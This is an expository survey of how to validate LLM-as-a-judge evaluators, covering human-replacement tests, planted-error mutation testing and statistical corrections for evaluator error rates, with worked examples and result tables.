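To run the test, the researcher draws a panel of three human labels at random for each item, then makes a copy in which the evaluator's label replaces one of the three. If the evaluator is a good substitute for a human, the labels in the mixed panels should agree about as well as those in the human panels.

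Omar and colleagues measure this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of labellers and doesn't depend on who they are:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example below, people and an evaluator have labelled six answers good (G) or bad (B). The last two columns show two possible results of the random replacement.

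| Answer | Three people | Evaluator | Mixed panel, lucky draw | Mixed panel, unlucky draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B B B | B | B B B | B B B |
| 2 | B B G | B | B B B | B B G |
| 3 | G G G | G | G G G | G G G |
| 4 | G G G | G | G G G | G G G |
| 5 | G G B | G | G G G | G G B |
| 6 | B B B | G | B B G | B B G |
| Alpha | 0.58 | – | 0.79 | 0.36 |

Each human panel contains three pairs of labels, which makes 18 pairs. Two panels are split, and each has two pairs that disagree, so the observed disagreement is 4/18, or 0.222. Nine of the 18 labels are "good" and nine are "bad", so two labels drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 9 × 9 / (18 × 17), or 0.529. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.222/0.529, or 0.58.

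The evaluator matches the majority label on answers 2 and 5, but it labels answer 6 good when all three people labeled it bad. In the lucky draw, its labels replace the two dissenting human labels, which leaves answer 6 as the only answer with split labels and raises alpha to 0.79. In the unlucky draw, its labels replace majority labels on answers 2 and 5, so those answers stay split, answer 6 becomes split too, and alpha falls to 0.36.

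Like the older test, this one allows the evaluator a small loss. The margin is a constant *c* times the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the human panels' alpha. With the default *c* of 0.1, replacing a label may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. In the example, the margin is 0.1 × 0.42, or 0.042. The evaluator's loss is well below this in the lucky draw and far above it in the unlucky one. For panels of more than three, the margin shrinks in proportion because one label has less effect on alpha.

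To limit the effect of chance, the researcher repeats the procedure hundreds of times, drawing a new sample of items and new labels each time. The evaluator passes if the mixed panels' alpha plus the margin is higher than the human panels' alpha in at least 95% of the rounds. The evaluator in the example would be far from passing, because even with the same six answers every time, it would fall short in four of every nine draws.

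Omar and colleagues chose 0.1 for *c* by simulating labellers whose error rates they controlled. With 200 items, the test passed 98% of evaluators that made fewer errors than people and about 1% of those that made more. It was less sensitive when there were only two possible labels, as with evaluators that return only pass or fail, and passed just 82% of the better evaluators.

### How often evaluators pass

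Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. By default, each model reasoned before it answered, and the models passed in 71 of 201 model–dataset pairs, or 35%. Counting the best prompting technique for each model raised the total to 95, or 47%. The higher figure is probably slightly inflated, because a model with up to five attempts at the same items has more chances to pass by luck.

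About 100 items were often enough for an evaluator to pass. Among evaluators that passed with 300 items, the typical one needed 111, so an evaluator that fails with 100 may still pass with more.

Whether an evaluator passed depended more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt. Every evaluator passed when predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews. None passed when rating the intensity of loneliness, where the alpha among people was 0.90 and even the best evaluator lowered it to 0.69.

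Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best record, passing with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets. But the human alpha was 0.12 or lower on five of those 16. Omar and colleagues advise against relying on the test when alpha is below 0.2, because there is then little shared judgement for an evaluator to preserve. Without those five, Gemini passed on 11 of 15.

The two replacement tests can also disagree. They gave the same result in 68 of the 94 cases where Omar and colleagues could run both. Each test passed a little under half of the evaluators, so they would have agreed on about half of the cases by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.44. On a dataset about irony, nine evaluators passed AltRA-Test and none passed the Alternative Annotator Test. On a dataset about conversation safety, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the Alternative Annotator Test. A claim that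 a model "can replace a human annotator" therefore depends partly on which test was used.

Both tests compare the evaluator with one typical labeller, but a team that relies on an evaluator usually uses it to replace the whole panel. Suppose three people each label 80% of yes-or-no items correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their majority label is correct about 90% of the time. An evaluator that is also 80% accurate could fairly replace one of them, but replacing all three with it would roughly double the error rate.

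### Does the evaluator stand out?

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) instead check whether an evaluator's level of agreement would make it stand out in a group of human labellers. They compare this to a Turing test. Three experts and 54 models compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and gave each one no credit, half credit or full credit. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.801.

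For each model, the researchers averaged its kappas with the three experts. To get a z-score, they subtracted the experts' average kappa from the model's and divided the result by the standard deviation of the experts' kappas. A model counted as human-like if its z-score was between −1 and 1 and its scores correlated at 0.80 or higher with the experts' average scores. Of the 54 models, 23 met both conditions. Another four had z-scores above 1, which Han and colleagues call "super-consistent".

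Unlike the replacement tests, this method treats unusually high agreement as a departure from human behaviour. It is also much rougher, because three experts form only three pairs and the standard deviation therefore rests on three numbers. The baseline isn't always the experts' average of 0.801, because Han and colleagues let it vary with the model in the group. One Qwen model had a kappa of 0.780 and a z-score of −0.04, so its baseline was close to 0.78. Bagel-34B counted as super-consistent with a kappa of 0.804, only 0.003 above the experts' average. The line between "human-like" and "super-consistent" is too uncertain to guide the choice of an evaluator.

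### Items with more than one defensible answer

Replacement tests still assume that each labeller gives one answer per item. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that a single answer loses information when an item has several defensible answers, which they call indeterminacy. Labellers usually have to pick one option, a method called forced choice. They can instead be asked for a response set, which contains every option they consider reasonable.

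Suppose ten people label two comments as toxic or not toxic, and three of the ten choose "toxic" each time. For the first comment, the other seven think only "not toxic" is reasonable. For the second, the other seven think both labels are reasonable but pick "not toxic" because they have to choose. The forced-choice labels are identical, but only three people would accept "toxic" for the first comment, while all ten would accept it for the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice labels alone can't distinguish such cases, even if nobody makes a mistake.

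This affects the choice of evaluator when people and models settle ambiguous cases differently. If people tend to pick "not toxic" when torn and a model tends to pick "toxic", the model will seem to disagree with them even though they would accept its answer. A model that also tends to pick "not toxic" in these cases will score higher without judging the comments any better.

To see how much this could matter, Guerdan and colleagues compared five models on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The ratings combine "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one option, so the researchers had to assume how often a person who chose it would also have accepted "toxic", a probability they call β. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of people would accept that label, then measured how often each model's decision to allow or remove a comment would match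 this standard.

The table shows which model each selection method would choose and how often that model's decisions matched people's. The response-set method picks the model with the smallest squared error in predicting how many people would accept each label.

| β | Best available model | Chosen by agreement with the majority label | Chosen by response-set error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 61% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 61% | Mistral Small, 6% |
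| 0.2 | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 68% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 68% | Mistral Small, 52% |
| 0.3 | Mistral Small, 84% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 55% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 79% |
| 0.4 | Mistral Small, 100% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 42% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 96% |

When β is 0.3, choosing the model that agrees most with the majority label gives one that matches people's decisions 55% of the time, when another would match them 84% of the time. Guerdan and colleagues describe this as 34% worse performance. When β is 0.2 or below, however, this usual method chooses the best model and the response-set method does badly. The ranking of evaluators can therefore depend on how people handle ambiguous comments, but nobody measured β, so this case doesn't show that majority labels gave the wrong ranking.

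Higher values of β also make a strangely large share of comments count as toxic. Mistral Small's decisions differed from people's on 94% of comments when β was 0 and on none when it was 0.4. Because raising β can only increase the number of comments that count as toxic, at least 94% of them must count as toxic at 0.4, and a program that removed every comment would do almost as well as Mistral Small.

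The remedy takes fairly little extra work. Researchers can collect response sets, or add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing an evaluator as three ratings per item without it.

Response sets record ambiguity within one person's judgement, but groups of people can also differ. AltRA-Test can hide these differences because it draws labels from everyone together. When Omar and colleagues pooled all 123 labellers of a conversation-safety dataset, four models passed. When they repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three all failed among Latinx labellers. These failures were narrow, and a model tested 13 times could easily fail once by chance, so they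 are a reason to collect more labels from that group before drawing conclusions about any of the three models.

### When people are a poor standard

If people label carelessly, almost at random, an evaluator that labels at random will be hard to tell apart from them. This problem especially affects AltRA-Test because its margin grows as people disagree more. In simulations, an evaluator that gave random labels never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend a minimum alpha of 0.2, which should rule out such cases. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well their labellers agreed, and to use a margin of 0.1 or less if agreement was low.

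High agreement doesn't guarantee good labels, though, because people can make the same mistakes. Take again three people who each label 80% of yes-or-no items correctly. If their errors are independent, any two of them agree on 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a perfect evaluator agrees with each of them on 80%, so it correctly looks better than a person. If they all get the same 20% wrong, they agree with each other on every item, and an evaluator that copies their mistakes looks perfect. A perfect evaluator still agrees with them on only 80%, so it looks worse than any of them.

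Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no test based only on human labels can detect errors that people and the evaluator share. They simulated a milder version of the problem, in which people and the evaluator tended to choose the same wrong label when they made a mistake. Evaluators that were worse than people still passed only 2% of the time. But the correct label was always the most likely one in this simulation, so it provides little evidence about items that most people get wrong.

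The same example explains why a better-than-human evaluator can look abnormal. When human errors are mostly independent, such an evaluator agrees with people unusually often. It will tend to pass a replacement test but may fail a test that requires it to be indistinguishable from a person. Omar and colleagues built a version of AltRA-Test that also fails evaluators for raising agreement too much, and in their simulations the pass rate of better-than-human evaluators dropped from 98% to 3%. This stricter version suits a study of how opinions vary, but not a team that wants the most accurate verdicts.

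Han and colleagues offer two explanations for their super-consistent models. The models may be filtering out individual people's mistakes, or they may be reproducing the majority view and missing subtleties that cause reasonable people to disagree. Readers can't tell from agreement figures which explanation is right, or why a model's agreement is low. GPT-5-chat had a kappa of 0.72 and a z-score of −1.85, well below the much older Llama 3 70B. It may have misjudged the answers, or it may have detected problems the experts missed.

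Deciding between such explanations requires correct labels from another source. Omar and colleagues had these for CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, where the average person was 94% accurate. They tested 45 combinations of model and prompt. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are reliable, but it doesn't show how well the test works on tasks such as checking a long proof, where many people may overlook the same error.

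## The case for testing the response to deliberate damage

The main argument for testing evaluators with deliberate damage is that the tester doesn't need a gold label. A tester who changes one step in a correct proof knows that the proof is now wrong, even if most readers would overlook the error. The damaged copy should score lower than the original, whatever score the original deserved. This argument is strongest for tasks where human labels are least reliable.

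Deliberate damage also supplies examples of rare errors. If one output in 100 contains a dangerous error, people have to label about 5,000 outputs to find 50 such errors, whereas a tester can plant 50 errors in 50 good outputs. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) used this approach for medical agents that skip a required laboratory check. Each damaged output also differs from the original in only one respect, so if the score doesn't change, the tester knows what kind of error the evaluator missed.

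### From testing software to testing evaluators

A program may pass all its tests because it works or because the tests are too weak to expose its faults. Mutation testing, which Richard Lipton proposed as a student in 1971, helps programmers find out which. They make a small change to the program, such as replacing an "and" with an "or", and run the tests again. If a test fails, it has "killed" the altered program, or mutant. The share of mutants killed is a measure of how good the tests are.

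In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) examined two assumptions behind this method. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that a program is either correct or close to a correct one, so the tests only have to rule out programs that are slightly wrong. The coupling effect is the idea that tests that catch very small changes also catch larger ones.

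Budd and colleagues proved the coupling effect for some simple programs, including decision tables, which list the actions to take under each combination of conditions. If every rule in a table leads to a different set of actions (and a few technical conditions hold), tests that kill every mutant with one altered entry also distinguish the table from all others with the same conditions and actions. The result fails if two rules can lead to the same actions. They give two tables that differ on at least one input but agree on eight others, which are enough to kill all the single-entry mutants.

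Researchers apply this method to an evaluator by treating it as the set of tests and the judged output as the program. Both assumptions still matter. The original output has to be good, because deleting a false sentence from a bad answer improves it. The evaluator's success at catching planted errors also has to predict its success at catching real ones. No one has proved the coupling effect for prose, so researchers have to check this by experiment.

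In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted related methods from software testing to programs that process language. Their invariance tests use harmless edits, such as swapping one city for another in a tweet to an airline. Their directional tests use edits that should push the result one way, such as adding "You are lame." to the tweet, which shouldn't make its sentiment more positive. Google's commercial sentiment model changed its prediction after 21% of the location swaps, and its sentiment score rose noticeably after 35% of the added insults. Neither kind of test needs labelled data, because each compares two predictions about nearly the same text.

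### Planted errors in FBI

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) applied both kinds of test to LLM judges. GPT-4-Turbo wrote answers to 500 prompts and then damaged them in 22 ways, from spelling mistakes to wrong formulas. Students checked every damaged answer and reclassified some as harmless because the change didn't deserve a lower score. The resulting benchmark, FBI, has 1,884 damaged answers and 516 harmless variants.

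The evaluators of the time missed more than half of the damage on average. Doddapaneni and colleagues also found that GPT-4-Turbo noticed more damage with a simple prompt than with a detailed rubric. The harmless variants put this in a different light:

| Type of edit | Score changed, simple prompt | Score changed, prompt with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to writing quality | 43% | 15% |
| Damage to facts | 46% | 27% |
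| Damage to instruction following | 43% | 20% |
| Damage to reasoning | 75% | 67% |
| Harmless edit | 29% | 4% |

The rubric made the evaluator less likely to change its score after any edit, but it was better at separating damage from harmless changes in three of the four categories. Damage to facts changed the score more often than a harmless edit did, by 17 percentage points with the simple prompt and 23 with the rubric. The rubric also gave a larger difference for instruction following and reasoning, and a slightly smaller one for writing. Someone who looked only at the damaged answers would have chosen the simple prompt.

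Llama-3-70B had the opposite problem. When the evaluators had the original answer as a reference, it gave a perfect score to at most 5% of the damaged answers in any category, which was the best overall result. But it gave a perfect score to only 13% of the harmless variants, compared with 63% for GPT-4-Turbo. It rarely gave any answer a perfect score, so it would have scored well on a test made only of damaged answers.

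Newer models can have the same problem. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) planted defects in class diagrams, which show the main concepts in a software system and how they relate, to make 547 mutants. The evaluators listed whatever problems they saw, and a mutant counted as detected if any item on the list matched the planted defect, so an evaluator could score well by complaining about everything. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-Codex each detected 87% of the mutants. But when people checked the two models' complaints about undamaged diagrams, only 36% of GPT-5-mini's were valid, compared with 64% of GPT-5.3-Codex's.

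The kill rate also depends on the mix of defects. The evaluators killed 82% of the mutants overall, but the rate was 98% for mutants with an attribute unrelated to the diagram's subject and only 62% for those with a missing attribute.

An evaluator can also find an error without lowering its score. Doddapaneni and colleagues noticed this in some of their evaluators' explanations. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an LLM auditor marked one type of planted fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but didn't lower the score as far as its rubric required. The paper suggests having the model list problems and using a fixed rule to turn the list into a score. Testers should check the output they plan to use, whether that is the list of problems or the score, because an evaluator may do well on one and badly on the other.

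### How MAWILE audits an evaluator

Hassell and colleagues designed MAWILE to combine harmless and damaging edits with a check for random variation. MAWILE first runs the evaluator several times on each unedited item and takes the most common verdict, or the average score, as the baseline. The disagreement between these runs measures how much the evaluator varies at random.

The user then chooses edits from a catalogue of 16 harmless and 7 damaging ones, adds new ones, or asks a planning model for suggestions. Each edit has a written specification of what it changes (the evaluator's prompt, its rubric, the user's request or the judged output), when it applies and how it should affect the verdict. The damaging edits include deleting the last part of an answer, inserting an unsupported claim and replacing the answer with a needless refusal. For the MT-Bench conversations, the planning model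 left out harmless edits that change an answer's length, because the rubric rewarded depth.

Some edits follow a fixed rule, and a language model writes the rest. A separate model checks that each harmless edit kept everything relevant to the verdict and that each damaging edit did the intended damage. MAWILE discards the edits that fail. The check is needed because even a paraphrase or a typo can accidentally change the meaning, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) uses a stricter check for errors planted in medical answers, in which a model also confirms that each error could plausibly change the patient's diagnosis or care.

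Finally, the evaluator judges the edited items, and MAWILE reports four measures:

- Accuracy is how often the baseline verdict matches the correct answer, if there is one.
- The repeat flip rate is how often the verdict changes when the same item is run again.
- The invariant flip rate is how often a harmless edit changes the verdict.
- The degradation detection rate is how often damage moves the verdict in the right direction.

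Hassell and colleagues tested three evaluators on three datasets. The evaluators gave a score from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, chose between two answers on Search Arena, and judged solutions to school maths problems right or wrong on GSM8K. They ran everything twice, once with Qwen 3.8 Max writing the edits and once with Kimi K3. Each cell gives the two results as percentages, in that order. Search Arena has no damage results because MAWILE doesn't use damaging edits when the evaluator compares two answers.

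| Dataset | Evaluator | Accuracy | Repeat flips | Flips after harmless edits | Damage detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.0 / 53.6 | 2.3 / 3.2 | 6.0 / 5.7 | 62.9 / 65.4 |
| MT-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.1 / 59.0 | 5.3 / 4.0 | 11.7 / 12.2 | 65.4 / 68.9 |
| MT-Bench | Gemma 3 4B | 51.2 / 49.6 | 0.5 / 0.1 | 2.8 / 2.4 | 47.4 / 53.0 |
| Search Arena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.0 / 58.0 | 5.3 / 5.2 | 10.5 / 10.5 | – |
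| Search Arena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.1 / 66.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 | 8.6 / 8.1 | – |
| Search Arena | Gemma 3 4B | 53.3 / 53.3 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 16.0 / 13.8 | – |
| GSM8K | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.8 / 96.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 41.1 / 54.9 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.4 / 98.0 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 48.6 / 67.6 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 4B | 90.4 / 90.8 | 0.7 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 3.6 | 10.0 / 9.2 |

The GSM8K results are the best argument for testing evaluators with deliberate damage. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 98% accurate, so it would have passed almost any comparison with correct labels, but it detected only 49% of the damage written by Qwen and 68% of that written by Kimi. Gemma 3 4B was 90% accurate and detected about 10% of the damage. An evaluator can probably reach most of the correct verdicts by checking the final number, but that check would miss a broken step that leaves the number intact.

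Some of these misses may not be mistakes, though. MAWILE's validation step confirms that the damage is present, but a solution with an unsupported remark may still be right overall, and a right-or-wrong verdict can't show a small loss of quality. Detection rates also vary widely by type of damage, which the average doesn't show. On MT-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 69% of Kimi's damage overall but none of the violations of the required format. Before rejecting an evaluator for a low detection rate, a team should read some of the cases it missed.

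Another weakness of the MT-Bench figures is that a harmless edit could move the score by a full point without counting as a flip, while any drop after damage counted as detection. An evaluator whose scores moved up or down by a point at random would therefore pass every harmless test and "detect" about half of the damage. Gemma 3 4B's detection rate was 47% to 53%, so it's hard to know how much damage it actually detected. Comparing how often the score fell after damage with how often it fell after harmless edits would help.

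Changing the model that wrote the edits changed the damage detection rate by 7.5 points on average, but the invariant flip rate by only 0.5 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on GSM8K, detection differed by 19 points, more than the gap between it and GPT-5.6 Luna, which was 8 points on Qwen's damage and 13 on Kimi's. The three evaluators ranked in the same order whichever model wrote the damage, so comparing evaluators on the same damaged items is fairly safe. Because the detection rate depends on how subtle the errors are, it means little on its own.

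### Other tools and their choice of edits

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool from RAND that edits only the judged output. One of its tests rewrites an answer so that the correct verdict flips. Others change the layout, wording or length, or send the same item again. For evaluators that score on a scale, the tool writes new answers to match each score. It can also plant violations in the transcript of an agent's work. People can review every edit before the evaluator sees it, and for the transcripts they changed 14 of the 16 damaged versions.

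Dev and colleagues tried the tool on four evaluators and four benchmarks. When the correct verdict flipped, the evaluators gave the new correct verdict only 50% of the time on a benchmark about national security and public safety, and 63% of the time on one about harmful content. On the agent transcripts, three evaluators each caught 14 of the 16 planted violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. The samples were small. The other benchmarks had only ten source items each, so one item could move a result by 10 percentage points.

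They also conclude that evaluators cope worse with changes in layout than with changes in meaning or wording. But in their results for student essays, graded from 1 to 6, layout changes did little or no harm beyond the evaluators' usual errors. The evaluators gave the expected score 35% to 53% of the time after three kinds of layout change, compared with 38% for exact copies and 60% after a paraphrase. MAWILE's repeated baseline runs guard against mistaking an evaluator's usual errors for the effect of a change.

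*EvalSense* (Dejl and Pearson, 2026) uses deliberate damage to choose between scoring methods. The tool, developed at NHS England, includes a guide that suggests methods for a given task and then tests them on the user's own data. In the paper's example, language models wrote clinical notes from 120 conversations between doctors and patients. A model then rewrote each note under three separate prompts, which asked it to rephrase the note without changing the meaning, to make small changes to the content, and to change the meaning significantly. A good method's scores should get worse with each increase in the level of change.

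Scores from the eight methods that used a language model correlated with the damage level at 0.92 to 0.999. Scores from methods that count shared words correlated much less, at 0.05 to 0.32, probably because an accurate note can be rephrased so that it shares few words with the reference, while a note with the wrong dose can share nearly all of them. Dejl and Pearson used this ranking to decide which methods to trust when the methods gave different models the highest score.

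The correlations are less useful for choosing among the eight, because they don't show how far the scores fell. Scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 would correlate perfectly with three evenly spaced levels of damage, even though a drop that small would rarely change a decision. The harmless rephrasing also counts as the lowest level, so a method that marks a note down for being reworded can still get a high correlation if it marks the other versions down further. Other studies increase the damage in finer steps. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), for example, adds an extra bracket to a growing share of programs.

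A fixed list of edits can also be wrong for a particular evaluator. For example, adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) therefore have an AI agent read what an evaluator is supposed to measure and design edits for it. For five evaluators, their tool produced 108 suitable types of edit, compared with seven from the Judge Reliability Harness. The tool found faults in all five, while the Harness found none in the evaluators of professionalism and toxicity.

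For each test, Ludwick and Hsiao check whether the type of edit suits the evaluator, whether the edited text contains the intended change, and whether the expected effect on the score follows in that case. About 40% of the test cases from both tools failed at least one check. The true figure is uncertain because language models did the checking, but a tester who skipped this step could mistake many faults in the tests for faults in the evaluator.

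The choice of edits can also change which evaluators look best. When Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models by how often they passed faithfulness tests, SANE's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with a ranking based on human labels. The correlation for the Harness's ranking was only 0.10, because the Harness gave similarly high pass rates to models of very different quality.

### Passing with the wrong standard

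Most of these tests check how an evaluator's verdicts respond to an edit, not whether its original verdicts were right. An evaluator that scores every answer two points too high, or uses the wrong criteria, can still give the same scores after harmless edits and lower scores after damaging ones. For example, an evaluator that relies on an outdated medical guideline could lower its score whenever a tester deletes a warning or invents a symptom, and still approve a dose that doctors no longer prescribe. Hassell and colleagues acknowledge that a stable evaluator may be applying an incorrect rubric, and that an audit without labels can't rule this out.

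Supporters can reply that choosing the damage already requires a standard of quality. The tester has to decide that deleting a warning makes an answer worse, and could also add outdated doses to the list of edits. This works for errors the tester knows about. But if the tester and the evaluator rely on the same outdated guideline, the test won't reveal the problem, just as a comparison with human labels can't reveal mistakes that people and the evaluator share.

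A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. An evaluator that misses obviously broken steps shouldn't be checking proofs, however often it agrees with people, but one that catches them may still be wrong about unaltered proofs.

In Hassell and colleagues' results, the evaluators that detected more damage were also more accurate on both MT-Bench and GSM8K. This is somewhat encouraging, but with only three evaluators it could easily be a coincidence. Ludwick and Hsiao took the safer approach of comparing each evaluator with human labels before testing it with edits. Their fluency evaluator's scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with expert ratings, so even perfect detection of fluency edits would be weak evidence that its scores measured what the experts meant by fluency.

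## The case for measuring an evaluator's errors and correcting for them

An evaluator doesn't have to be accurate to be useful if its users know how often it is wrong. Medical researchers have long used tests that miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones to estimate how common a disease is. If they know both error rates, they can work out how many people are really sick. A team that wants to know how often its chatbot fails can do the same with an evaluator's verdicts and also state how uncertain the corrected figure is.

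On this view, an evaluator doesn't have to reach a certain kappa or detect a certain share of planted errors. Even a mediocre evaluator can give a sound estimate if its error rates are known and corrected for. Without those rates, a much better evaluator's estimate is off by an unknown amount, and running it on more outputs makes the estimate look more precise without removing the bias.

High agreement with people doesn't remove this danger. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that statistical tests on uncorrected evaluator scores too often show a difference where there is none. By many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when evaluators agreed with people almost perfectly. This is probably because such evaluators make few random errors, so even a small bias in favour of one system can look statistically significant.

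### Correcting a pass rate

The correction uses two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the evaluator passes, or 1 minus its false alarm rate. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails, which is the same as its recall. The outputs that an evaluator passes are a mixture of good ones and bad ones that it missed:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

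Solving this for the true pass rate gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 80% of 1,000 outputs. The true pass rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 0.77. As a check, if 769 outputs are good, the evaluator passes about 731 of them and about 69 of the 231 bad ones, for a total of 800.

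Sensitivity and specificity usually come from a validation set, so they are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues include this in the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *t*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*g* + (1 − *t*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*b*] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *p* and *t* are the observed and corrected pass rates, *s* is sensitivity, *c* is specificity and *n* is the number of outputs that the evaluator judged. The validation set contains *g* good outputs and *b* bad ones. For the example, with equal numbers of each, the formula gives these approximate 95% intervals:

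| Human-labelled outputs | Interval for the true pass rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 63% to 91% |
| 200 | 70% to 84% |
| 1,000 | 72% to 82% |
| Error rates known exactly | 73% to 81% |

An interval around the uncorrected 80% would run from 77.5% to 82.5%. It is narrower than any of these, but it doesn't contain the true value.

The formula becomes unreliable as its denominator approaches zero. The denominator is also the factor by which, as Collot and colleagues showed, an evaluator shrinks the gap between two systems. It is zero when the evaluator passes good and bad outputs equally often, and the observed pass rate then contains no information about quality. When it is slightly above zero, small errors in the estimated sensitivity or specificity cause large errors in the corrected pass rate. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, an evaluator would pass 57.7% of the outputs in the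 example. A team that underestimated the sensitivity by 3 points would calculate a true pass rate of 0.077 / 0.07, or 110%. The same mistake with the original evaluator would move the estimate only from 77% to 81%.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The correction removed most of the bias from GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of six models' win rates, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so they could only distinguish models whose win rates were far apart.

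A team with human labels could also ignore the evaluator and report the share of outputs that people passed. In the worked example, this would take about 270 randomly chosen labels to give an interval 10 points wide, while the corrected evaluator would need about 290, even with unlimited evaluator verdicts. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that both must exceed about 85% before the correction can give a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. None of the seven evaluators they placed on this scale for Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction is more attractive when a team can reuse one set of labels for many estimates.

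### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the evaluator's average without using separate error rates. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the team measures the average difference between the human verdicts and the evaluator's. It then adds that difference to the evaluator's average on the remaining outputs. If people pass 76% of the sample and the evaluator passes 79%, the difference is −3 points, so an observed pass rate of 80% becomes 77%. The method also works for scores on a scale.

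A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the evaluator gets:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (evaluator's average on the rest − evaluator's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves the evaluator out. The best value depends on how closely the evaluator's verdicts follow the human ones, and for a useless evaluator it is 0. In the worked example, PPI++ would need about 145 labels for a 10-point interval, half as many as the error-rate correction.

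Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples even the original method is more precise than the error-rate correction unless the evaluator is perfect. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using people's votes on 10% of the comparisons and verdicts from GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 on the rest. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the error-rate correction.

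But 10% of the comparisons was only 41 to 49 votes, and a standard interval from those votes alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide. Neither correction was better than leaving the evaluators out. The evaluators' sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is no better than guessing, so their verdicts could add little information.

Another option is to estimate the pass rate and both error rates together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. For pass-or-fail verdicts, Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that this is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses a constrained version that can also account for an evaluator being more reliable on some kinds of output than others.

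The error-rate correction still has one important advantage over prediction-powered inference, which is that the labelled sample doesn't need the same share of good outputs as the rest. Suppose a team labels equal numbers of good and bad outputs. People pass 50% of them and the evaluator in the example passes 62.5%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 12.5-point difference from the evaluator's 80% pass rate and gives 67.5%, which is more than 9 points too low. The error-rate correction still gives 77%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the true pass rate changed but the evaluator's error rates didn't.

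### How many human labels an evaluator can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such correction can achieve. They considered pass-or-fail verdicts, a random sample of human labels and methods that give the right answer on average. Adding an evaluator is then worth at most as much as multiplying the number of labels by

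1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the correct ones. In the worked example, ρ² is 0.47, so each label can do the work of at most 1.9 labels.

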